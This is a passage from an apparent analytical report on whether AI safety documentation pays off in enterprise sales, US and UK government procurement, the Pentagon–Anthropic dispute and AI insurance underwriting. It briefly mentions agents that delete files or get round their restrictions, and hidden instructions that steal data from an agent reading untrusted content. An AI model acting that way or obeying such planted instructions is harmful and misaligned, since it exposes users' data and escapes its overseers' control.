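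|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | Still ahead of Anthropic, but down 1.5 points |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The months after the backlash are a better test. Anthropic gained about 16.6 points between February and May, or 5.5 a month, and overtook OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). That was only 0.6 points a month faster than just before the backlash. The difference could come from a better reputation, but it could as easily come from new products or changes in how Ramp counts. These figures also can't show whether reputation kept growth from slowing.

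Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks image played a part in Anthropic's growth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex were roughly comparable, and Codex was cheaper and better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was growing so fast that it had to limit customers' usage. Kharazian suggests that Anthropic had simply become "cool", and cites the singer Katy Perry, who announced a switch to Claude.

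However, benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what engineers value. People who use a coding agent all day may notice differences that a test misses, and the executives in Wang and colleagues' survey said that Anthropic's models had improved quickly at coding. Anthropic was also popular with engineers and early adopters from the start, and their recommendations would have spread through their companies. Even if Kharazian is right, businesses were responding to an image that came largely from Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses, and that dispute could have happened even if its system cards had been much shorter.

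The usage limits also matter because Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve all the customers it had. In early 2026, a system card that attracted new customers would therefore have brought in little extra revenue unless Anthropic raised prices.

### A 319-page card and a slow seller

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, soon after it published the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In its first month of sales, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of the spending.

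Ramp considered Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market and blamed its weak uptake on price. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol. Anthropic's customers mostly stayed with cheaper models. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a Ramp breakdown in which Opus 4.8 took 28% of their spending in July and Fable took 8%, though its figures differ slightly from those above. Kharazian later also blamed the data storage rules, Kitson reports, and credited OpenAI's recovery to products that appealed to developers.

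Fable might have sold even less with a shorter card, and some of the banks or hospitals that bought it may have read the long one closely. But any effect the card's thoroughness had on sales wasn't large enough to overcome a price twice as high and an unpopular data policy.

Growth of 45% in a quarter is still very fast, so the slowdown is also easy to exaggerate. According to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's had risen 35% since the start of the quarter to more than $40 billion. OpenAI's recovery barely showed at first in the number of paying businesses. In August, Anthropic gained 0.34 points and OpenAI 0.09, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI seems to have gained mainly by selling more to existing customers.

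Falling prices may have made it harder to charge extra for anything, including safety. The average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from its March peak to $0.68. Some companies made cheaper models the default for all staff because they found them good enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI developers. A company that has just moved its staff to a cheaper model is unlikely to pay more for a better system card, though it might use system cards to choose between two models at the same price.

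### Who spends the money

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported in November that about 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the median company in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median company overall.

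A developer can brief its largest customers privately, answer their questions one at a time and show them test results under a confidentiality agreement, so those customers have little need of the public card. The many small customers need it because nobody will brief them, but a company spending $16 per employee is unlikely to have anyone who can read 212 pages. The customers that both need the card and can read it are probably medium-sized companies in fields such as health and finance, which bring in only part of the remaining 20%.

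Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Engineers usually find out whether a coding model writes bad code by using it, so they need the developer's own description of its quality less than any other customers do. They are less able to judge rare, serious problems, such as an agent that deletes files or gets round its restrictions, and could learn something new about these from a detailed card.

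Customer support grew from 0.8% of assigned spending in June to 13.3% in October. A support chatbot talks to the public, so an offensive or false answer can embarrass the company or cost it money. Documentation on harmful requests and reliability should therefore matter more to these buyers than to a team of programmers. However, Kharazian expects support buyers to choose fast, cheap models, and the most expensive models have the longest system cards.

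### Transparency scores and market shares

If buyers strongly rewarded openness, the more transparent developers should be selling more. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al., December 2025) can be compared with Ramp's figures for four developers.

| Developer | Position in the 2025 index | Businesses paying it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | 44.8% (October 2026) |
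| OpenAI | Middle group | 40.6% (October 2026) |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 14 out of 100, joint last | Under 2% (February 2026), 6.3% (October 2026) |
| Google | Middle group | 4.7% (February 2026) |

In February, SpaceXAI had fewer paying customers than Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, which fits the idea that openness helps win customers. But Google had far fewer than Anthropic or OpenAI, although all three are in the index's middle group for transparency. Google's figure is probably too low, because many businesses get its Gemini models as part of office software they already pay for. Ramp's monthly posts give no figures for IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies in the index.

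A comparison of four companies is weak evidence. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between sales and transparency would have a 1 in 24 chance of occurring by luck. The companies also differ in many other ways, including model quality, price, age and number of salespeople. The transparency ranking also depends on the measure used, since Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation among the most complete.

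SpaceXAI's share of businesses rose by 2.2 points between September and October, twice Anthropic's gain and the fastest rise of any developer in Kharazian's report. Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and plenty of computing power. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the company shared no information in 2025 about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. Its practices may have improved since, but a very low transparency score evidently didn't stop businesses from buying.

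Companies that sell mainly to other businesses publish more, which is the best evidence that documentation is rewarded. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the gap is largest for information on what goes into a model, such as its training data. The four business-focused companies averaged around five times as many points in this area as the other nine. Customers may well have asked for this information, because corporate lawyers care about the copyright status of training data, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Stanford HAI reads the scores as evidence that transparency depends mainly on each company's own choices rather than on industry-wide incentives.

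Corporate trust in AI developers has risen even as developers have, on average, published less. Average transparency index scores fell between 2024 and 2025, partly because the index itself changed. Over roughly the same period, the share of large companies comfortable using models hosted directly by an AI developer rose from about 40% to about 80%, according to Wang and colleagues. This comfort has more to do with data security than with model safety. Experience with the products and a record of keeping data safe are likelier explanations for the rise than documentation.

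### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe what drives their business and can be sued for misleading investors, so a share prospectus is a more reliable guide than advertising to what a company thinks its customers want. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, mentions safety on its cover. It describes the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with a commitment to safety and responsibility, and explains that Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. That wording presents safety as an obligation that could compete with profit, rather than as a way to sell more.

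*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. In that section, Anthropic warns that the Pentagon dispute, which seemed to improve its image with some buyers, could lead others to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also discusses the data retention problem.

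Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. That would be odd if its managers believed customers came for its safety, although they may only have wanted to avoid alarming investors. He also reports that the core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On that account, the company expects to keep its customers by having the most capable models.

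## National government contracts

A White House memo from December 2025 requires US federal agencies to ask for a model card or something similar when they buy a language model. The memo sets no standard for how detailed the card should be. An agency can give a better card a higher score only if it has announced that it will. Documentation had no apparent effect on the largest awards to frontier developers. The Defense Department offered the same maximum sum to four companies whose published safety reports ranged from about 120 pages to none.

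### Two White House memos

In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued two memos on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to obtain documentation that helps them understand a system and track its performance. It doesn't mention model cards or system cards.

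The April memo has stricter requirements for high-impact uses, such as AI whose output is the main basis for a decision about someone's housing, credit or safety. An agency planning such a use must tell bidders what documentation it will need, and should ask for enough information to complete an impact assessment. A supplier that can't provide this information may lose the contract, but the memo includes no reward for providing more than the assessment needs.

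A footnote does mention robust documentation as something agencies could use to compare bids. This documentation covers coding languages, testing scripts and decisions made in developing the model, and is meant to make it easier to switch suppliers. A developer that hopes its documentation will win and keep customers may be reluctant to write documentation that helps them leave. Most of a system card would be little use for switching suppliers.

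OMB puts more weight on testing. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one where practicable, and contracts must let them keep testing afterwards. When an agency runs its own independent evaluation, the supplier shouldn't have access to the test data. Such testing makes the developer's own results less important, much as a trial does for a corporate buyer.

The second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To check this, agencies must request four things from every supplier of a language model:

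- an acceptable use policy
- "Model, System, and/or Data Cards"
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

OMB says the cards should outline "all essential information" about the product, and that they often summarise the training process, the risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores. The memo sets no minimum length and lists no required tests. OMB notes that suppliers rarely produce all three kinds of card, and the memo's "and/or" wording suggests that one is enough. A two-page model card could probably meet the requirement.

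Agencies may ask for more if they need it, particularly when the public will use the model. These requests should concern the two principles, and can cover the methods and results of bias tests, a developer's standing instructions to its model, the kinds of output its filters block, and any training done outside the United States. Much of a long system card covers tests on weapons and automated AI research, which have little to do with either principle, so a developer could satisfy even a demanding agency with a good short report on bias.

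Under another footnote, agencies mainly use the disclosures to confirm that a model complies, but they may also use them to evaluate offers if the solicitation, the document that invites bids, includes relevant criteria. Neither memo tells agencies to score documentation. Suppose an agency scores bids for a chatbot out of 100 and gives 10 of the points to documentation. If a detailed card earns 9 and a thin one earns 5, the four-point lead will decide the contract only when the bids are otherwise close. If the agency only requires a card, the detailed one earns no extra points.

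More detail can also create legal risk. OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that agencies can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The more claims a supplier makes about its model, the more it has to check and keep accurate when the model changes.

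Agencies often buy AI through resellers and software integrators, and OMB acknowledges that these companies depend on the developer for information. If the developer publishes a card, all of them can pass it on, so the developer doesn't have to share a private document with each one separately. However, a short public card would save nearly as much trouble as a long one.

The requirements also have gaps. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticised the December memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to update those contracts only where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend them. Both memos exempt national security systems, although the second encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can. The second also expires after two years unless OMB extends it, so federal demand for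 cards may not last.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. Its first attempt at standard terms for AI was a March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required suppliers to provide "existing commercial documentation" on request, including "system cards or equivalent documentation", methods of testing for bias, known limitations and performance figures.

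The word "existing" limited the burden on suppliers by letting them hand over documents they already had. Under the draft, confidential documents would also stay private unless the law specifically required their release. City suppliers, who worried that competitors would read their AI fact sheets, might have welcomed this protection. But it also gave suppliers less reason to publish anything, since they could meet the requirement with a confidential file.

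GSA published a revised draft in June, and its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), set a deadline of 3 August for comments. Under a new protection, suppliers would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). However, the requirement on bias became stricter. The June draft required suppliers to "ensure" that a model was unbiased, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). A system card can report how a model did on a test of political bias, but no document can guarantee that every answer will be neutral.

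The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is milder. A supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model's answers must indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles". The clause still lets agencies request documentation and testing methods related to those principles (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman reacted to the change with "Hallelujah".

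Suppliers may find it hard to know what evidence would satisfy an agency. The government can test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the last term could mean very different things to different people. A developer could publish 20 pages of careful results on political questions and still fail a test designed by officials who define ideology differently.

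Disclosing a new model's flaws could also put a supplier at a disadvantage. A supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. If a supplier disclosed in a model card that a new model was less honest than its predecessor, then moved an agency to it, the supplier might have to notify the government, which can suspend use at any time. A competitor that had never tested for honesty would have nothing to report. The government's right to run its own tests reduces the advantage of not testing, but only if officials think to test for the same flaw.

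The clause does offer one concrete benefit for disclosing more. Main contractors must normally pass its restrictions on foreign control down to their AI subcontractors, but not for "fully open" models. According to the law firm Wiley's October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a fully open model's architecture, parameters, code and training, validation and testing datasets must all be public. Open-weight models don't qualify because their developers publish the trained parameters but not the training code and data.

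Contractors could therefore find it easier to use a developer of such a model. But a safety report, however long, would not qualify a developer for the exemption. The developer has to publish the model's ingredients, which for a frontier developer would mean giving away most of what it sells.

| Rule | Does it ask for a card? | What must the document contain? | Does more detail earn a higher score? |
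|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's April 2025 memo | No | For high-impact uses, enough for an impact assessment | Only if the agency makes documentation a criterion |
| OMB's December 2025 memo, minimum | Yes, a model, system and/or data card | "Essential information", with no required tests | Only if the solicitation includes it |
| The same memo, enhanced request | Yes, plus further information | Bias tests, model instructions, filters and similar details | Only if the solicitation includes it |
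| GSA's March 2026 draft | Yes, a system card or equivalent, on request | Existing documents sufficient to show compliance | No |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | It asks for documentation on request | Material and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles | No score reported, but fully open models get an exemption |

The clause is too new to have much of a record. GSA planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and a formal rulemaking is still to come.

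### How Britain asks about AI

Britain also requires transparency without promising a reward for it. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The record describes what the tool does, who supplied it, how it works, what data it uses and what the risks are.

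The department has to write this record even when it buys the tool from a company, so it needs the supplier's help. A supplier with good documentation can answer the department's questions quickly. That should make the supplier easier to work with, and an official choosing between two similar products might take it into account. But the record covers a tool that the department is using or testing, so much of the work comes after the department has chosen a supplier.

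A separate procurement policy note, *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement*, suggests that departments ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bid and whether AI is part of the service they offer. The sample questions are for information only, so a fuller answer earns no points. Departments can ask for more detail where AI creates a risk, and they can make documentation an award criterion if it is relevant to the contract. In practice, much as in the United States, a supplier gains from better documentation only when a particular buyer has decided to score it.

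The British approach makes the buyer publish its record, so other departments can see which supplier provided enough information to complete it properly. If an American agency files a system card away, neither the public nor the next agency learns anything from it. The British records could eventually help well-documented suppliers, although the name of a department already using the product probably helps them more.

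### Four developers, one ceiling

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for military use. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The four companies had published very different amounts of information about the safety of their current models.

| Company | Leading model in mid-July 2025 | Safety documentation published by then | Ceiling |
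|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | System card of about 120 pages, released with the model in May | $200 million |
| OpenAI | o3 | System card released with the model in April | $200 million |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short model card in April, about three weeks after the first release, and a fuller technical report in June | $200 million |
| xAI | Grok 4 | No model or system card | $200 million |

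xAI had released Grok 4 only days before the announcement and published a model card for it in August. The day before that release, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, the social network. Neither the missing card nor the incident kept xAI off the list.

The OMB rules couldn't have changed this outcome. The April memo applied only to solicitations issued at least 180 days later, from 30 September, and the December memo didn't exist yet. Both also exempt national security systems. In a comparable civilian purchase today, the agency would have to request a card, so xAI would have to produce one sooner than it did.

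Because the ceilings were identical, the Pentagon probably didn't pay more for thorough public documentation. It may still have considered safety information, since the companies could have answered questions in private and officials could have tested the models themselves. A ceiling also only limits spending, so the announcement wouldn't show whether the department later gave more work to the developers with better documentation. The department may have given all four companies the same limit because it wanted several suppliers and saw no reason to negotiate a different one with each.

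Prices in civilian deals that summer and autumn are even weaker evidence of what documentation is worth. GSA arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for $1 each, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The companies were giving up revenue to become established in government. Agencies had almost no way to pay more for a product with a better system card, although they could still have used one product more than another.

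### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic arguably had the most detailed safety documentation of the four companies, but it was the only one the Pentagon tried to exclude. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

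The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law, not a private company, should decide what the armed forces may do. Officials said they had no plans for the two uses Anthropic feared. They also didn't want to depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. This concern is reasonable even for a military buyer that shares the supplier's views on surveillance, because a commander can't stop to negotiate terms of service.

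Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a human. It also argued that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI. The government can buy location records and other personal data about Americans, and a capable model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey existing law would not necessarily prevent that. Anthropic supported most other military uses, and Claude was already running on classified networks.

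Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The laws that allow this designation are meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth said at first that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in March was narrower, and Anthropic understood it to cover only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

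OpenAI announced an agreement on the night of the deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly through its technical safeguards and staff. The Pentagon was therefore willing to buy from a company with publicly stated limits, and the dispute was largely over who would have the final say.

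Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers in wartime than to Anthropic's financial losses. As of April, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts, while civilian agencies were free to use it. Both rulings were provisional and left open whether the designations were lawful.

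The dispute also affected the terms for civilian contracts. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes GSA's March draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". In that draft, GSA claimed the right to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Under these terms, a developer could have had to switch off some of its safeguards, however well it had documented them. GSA removed both provisions in June. Pullin and colleagues note that the revised licence covered only the purposes and work defined in each contract.

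The Pentagon agreement, worth $200 million over two years, was a small part of Anthropic's business. At the company's average revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $200 million is a little over one day's sales. The designation threatened far more revenue because military contractors are also large commercial customers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Rao made that forecast to persuade a judge, and Anthropic's rapid growth since then doesn't show how much the dispute cost it.

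Some of the business that Anthropic lost presumably went to OpenAI. The Ramp figures can't show how much of Anthropic's loss the public reaction made up for.

The case shows that a developer can lose a government contract over a safety commitment. The Pentagon objected to what Anthropic prohibited, not to how well the company had described it, so the case doesn't test safety documentation, even though an acceptable use policy is one of the four items on OMB's list.

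## What insurers look at when they price AI risk

Insurers rarely seem to price AI risk from a developer's safety documentation. The few that specialise in AI mostly run their own tests or study lawsuits, while insurers selling ordinary technology policies price them on revenue, headcount and past claims. Many insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI losses altogether. Consultants often promise 10 to 20% off premiums for well-documented AI governance, but they don't name an insurer that gives the discount.

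### How an insurer sets a price

Underwriting is an insurer's decision on whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. The price starts from the loss the insurer expects:

premium = chance of a claim × average claim + costs and margin

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $10,000. If the insurer needs another $6,700 to cover its staff, its profit and bad years, the premium is $16,700. If a document persuaded the insurer that the chance was 0.9%, the company would save $1,000, or 6% of the premium. The company could save more if the insurer had set a high margin because it knew little about the risk. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that detailed documentation could pay.

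Insurers normally estimate these numbers from past claims, but AI has produced few, and AI losses vary so widely that their average would be almost meaningless. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in a case over an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

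Many clients can also suffer a loss at the same time. If an insurer has 1,000 clients like the one above and their failures are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 less than once every 500 years. If they all rely on the same AI model and one flaw hits them all, the insurer might go 99 years without a claim and then owe $1 billion. Losses still average $10 million a year, but the insurer collects only $16.7 million a year in premiums, far less than it would owe at once. A system card might convince the insurer that such a flaw is unlikely, but if one occurred, the claims would still arrive together. The insurer would therefore have to hold a lot of capital or accept fewer clients who use that model.

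Insurers also know less about a client's AI than the client does. The companies most worried about their AI are the most eager to buy cover, and a company may take less care once it is insured. This information gap is Akerlof's lemons problem with the roles reversed, since the buyer has the private information. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability outright, including the one for information asymmetry.

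Much of the information insurers lack is about the client. They want to know which models a company uses, what it uses them for, and who checks the results. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that underwriters collected little data on clients' use of AI. A developer writes a system card before most clients have used the model, so an insurer can't learn from it how a particular hospital will use the model.

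### Exclusions

An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from an insurance policy's coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, wrote the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them as follows.

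| Form | Part of the policy | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of insurance agents. It makes no exception for well-tested models. If a chatbot's answer injures somebody, an insurer that has added CG 40 47 can refuse the claim even if the developer published 212 pages about the model.

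Documentation could still matter earlier, when an insurer decides whether to add the exclusion. The forms are optional, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. An insurer that excludes too much may also lose customers. A company with good evidence about its AI would presumably negotiate from a better position, but McMullin gave no example of a company that had used such evidence this way.

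It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to an investigation by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, obtained approval and said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

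The approval rate is a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh was still warning that a broad AI exclusion could cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

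Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for insurance sold to directors and professional firms. CSIS quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could trigger it. It also excludes claims over a company's own AI policies and procedures, so a company that wrote careful AI rules and was sued over them might have to pay for its own defence.

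### Where 55 AI threats stand

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of the market. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May. The threats come mainly from security catalogues and include hallucination (confident false output), hijacked agents and biased decisions. The 26 items are 14 AI products or endorsements, six older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six sets of exclusions.

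Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, silent or lacking a public position. "Silent" means that an older policy neither covers nor excludes the loss, so the outcome would depend on a dispute over wording. The coders discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious answer when they couldn't settle one. They used language models to help find sources, but not to assign codes.

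Leung and colleagues sorted the results into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What insurers do |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, biased output, model drift (performance that decays as conditions change) | Several say they cover it |
| Silent | Staff using unapproved AI tools, attacks that run up a computing bill | Older policies might pay |
| Actively excluded | AI-generated drawings or specifications, under some policies for design professionals | They remove the loss in writing |
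| Outside conventional insurance | Deliberate exaggeration of what an AI product does, one model's failure hitting many clients at once | Ordinary policies aren't built for it |

In 969 combinations, insurers had taken no public position or the product had nothing to do with the threat. Of the other 461, the coders marked 243 (52.7%) as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The figure for covered threats is an upper limit, because a product page that mentioned hallucination counted as cover for it, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues counted the three Verisk forms as excluding only three threats, although a court could read the wording much more broadly.

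An analysis of ordinary corporate insurance found far less cover. The Geneva Association adapted a table from the broker Aon that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of policy. CSIS counted 112 combinations, with cover available in 13, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. Leung and colleagues found more cover mostly because they included products designed for AI. A company that wants dependable AI cover will usually have to buy a specialist policy.

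The insurability study didn't record what evidence insurers demand or what they charge, but a companion paper hints at which risks they prefer to cover. It matched the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common threat in recent incidents. Insurers may prefer drift because they can measure it by comparing a system's accuracy with an agreed target. If so, one number that an insurer can check would help a developer more than a long description of its safety culture.

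Some risks call for changing the product before documenting it. Attackers can use hidden instructions to steal data from an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The bank's email agent from the section on corporate buyers could easily have all three features. Leung and colleagues recommend removing at least one of them before relying on insurance. They also doubt that insurance will cover companies that knowingly make exaggerated claims about their AI, because liability policies have long excluded deliberate misrepresentation. A developer that exaggerated its safety tests in a system card would probably face the same problem.

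### What specialist insurers ask for

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The specialists that sell it differ a good deal in what they treat as evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the consultant Joerg Proeve, describes most of the methods below, and CSIS gives the policy limits.

| Insurer or agency | What it covers | Main evidence |
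|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance below an agreed level | The system's measured accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Its own evaluations, plus outside certificates |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | Certification to its AIUC-1 standard, with thousands of simulated attacks |
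| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Data on past AI litigation |

Munich Re has sold aiSure policies since 2018. It agrees a target with the client, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. It insured one mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. Armilla's founder says the company can project a model's probability of failure without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*). Armilla has carried out more than 500 evaluations. Testudo relies least on what clients say about their own systems because it starts from court cases, but Proeve considers the litigation data thin.

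AIUC is the clearest case of a company that combines a standard with insurance. A client has its AI system tested and certified against AIUC-1, then buys cover underwritten by the insurer Beazley. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann. A system earns the certificate by passing tests. Poor records might make the audit harder to pass, but nothing in these accounts suggests that better-written records would lower the premium for a client that has passed.

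Documents play some part. Armilla says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it uses outside evaluations and certificates, including ones for ISO/IEC 42001, in its underwriting. It also partners with Trustible, which sells AI governance software, and says in *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* that Trustible's customers can "streamline their path" to Armilla's cover. That suggests well-organised records may save time, though this is a smaller benefit than a lower price for every year of cover.

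Proeve points out that when insurers test AI themselves, their results aren't independent, because they also want to sell the policy. However, an insurer that passes a bad model has to pay the claims, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than a developer testing its own model.

Insurance can also replace some documentation. Some insurance products work like the warranties in Grossman's theory. Armilla evaluated and insured a loan-decision model made by the lending company MKIII, so MKIII could offer credit unions a contractual guarantee of the model's performance (Armilla (2025)). A credit union with that guarantee doesn't need to understand the test results. The guarantee might win MKIII more customers than a longer model card would.

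Most technology companies don't go through any of this. They buy an errors and omissions policy from a company such as Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox and add an AI endorsement. The policy covers claims that their product or service failed. Proeve says the insurer sets the price from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing how the model behaves. Two developers that matched on those factors would pay the same, even if their safety reports were very different. If a better report brought in more customers, the premium might rise along with revenue.

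Some insurers have begun to look at AI specifically. The cyber insurer Cowbell added AI-specific factors to its risk ratings in July, and Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Fenwick, a law firm, advises clients to look out for new AI questions on application forms. But a more detailed answer benefits the applicant only if the underwriter uses it to set the terms.

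### The 10 to 20% discount

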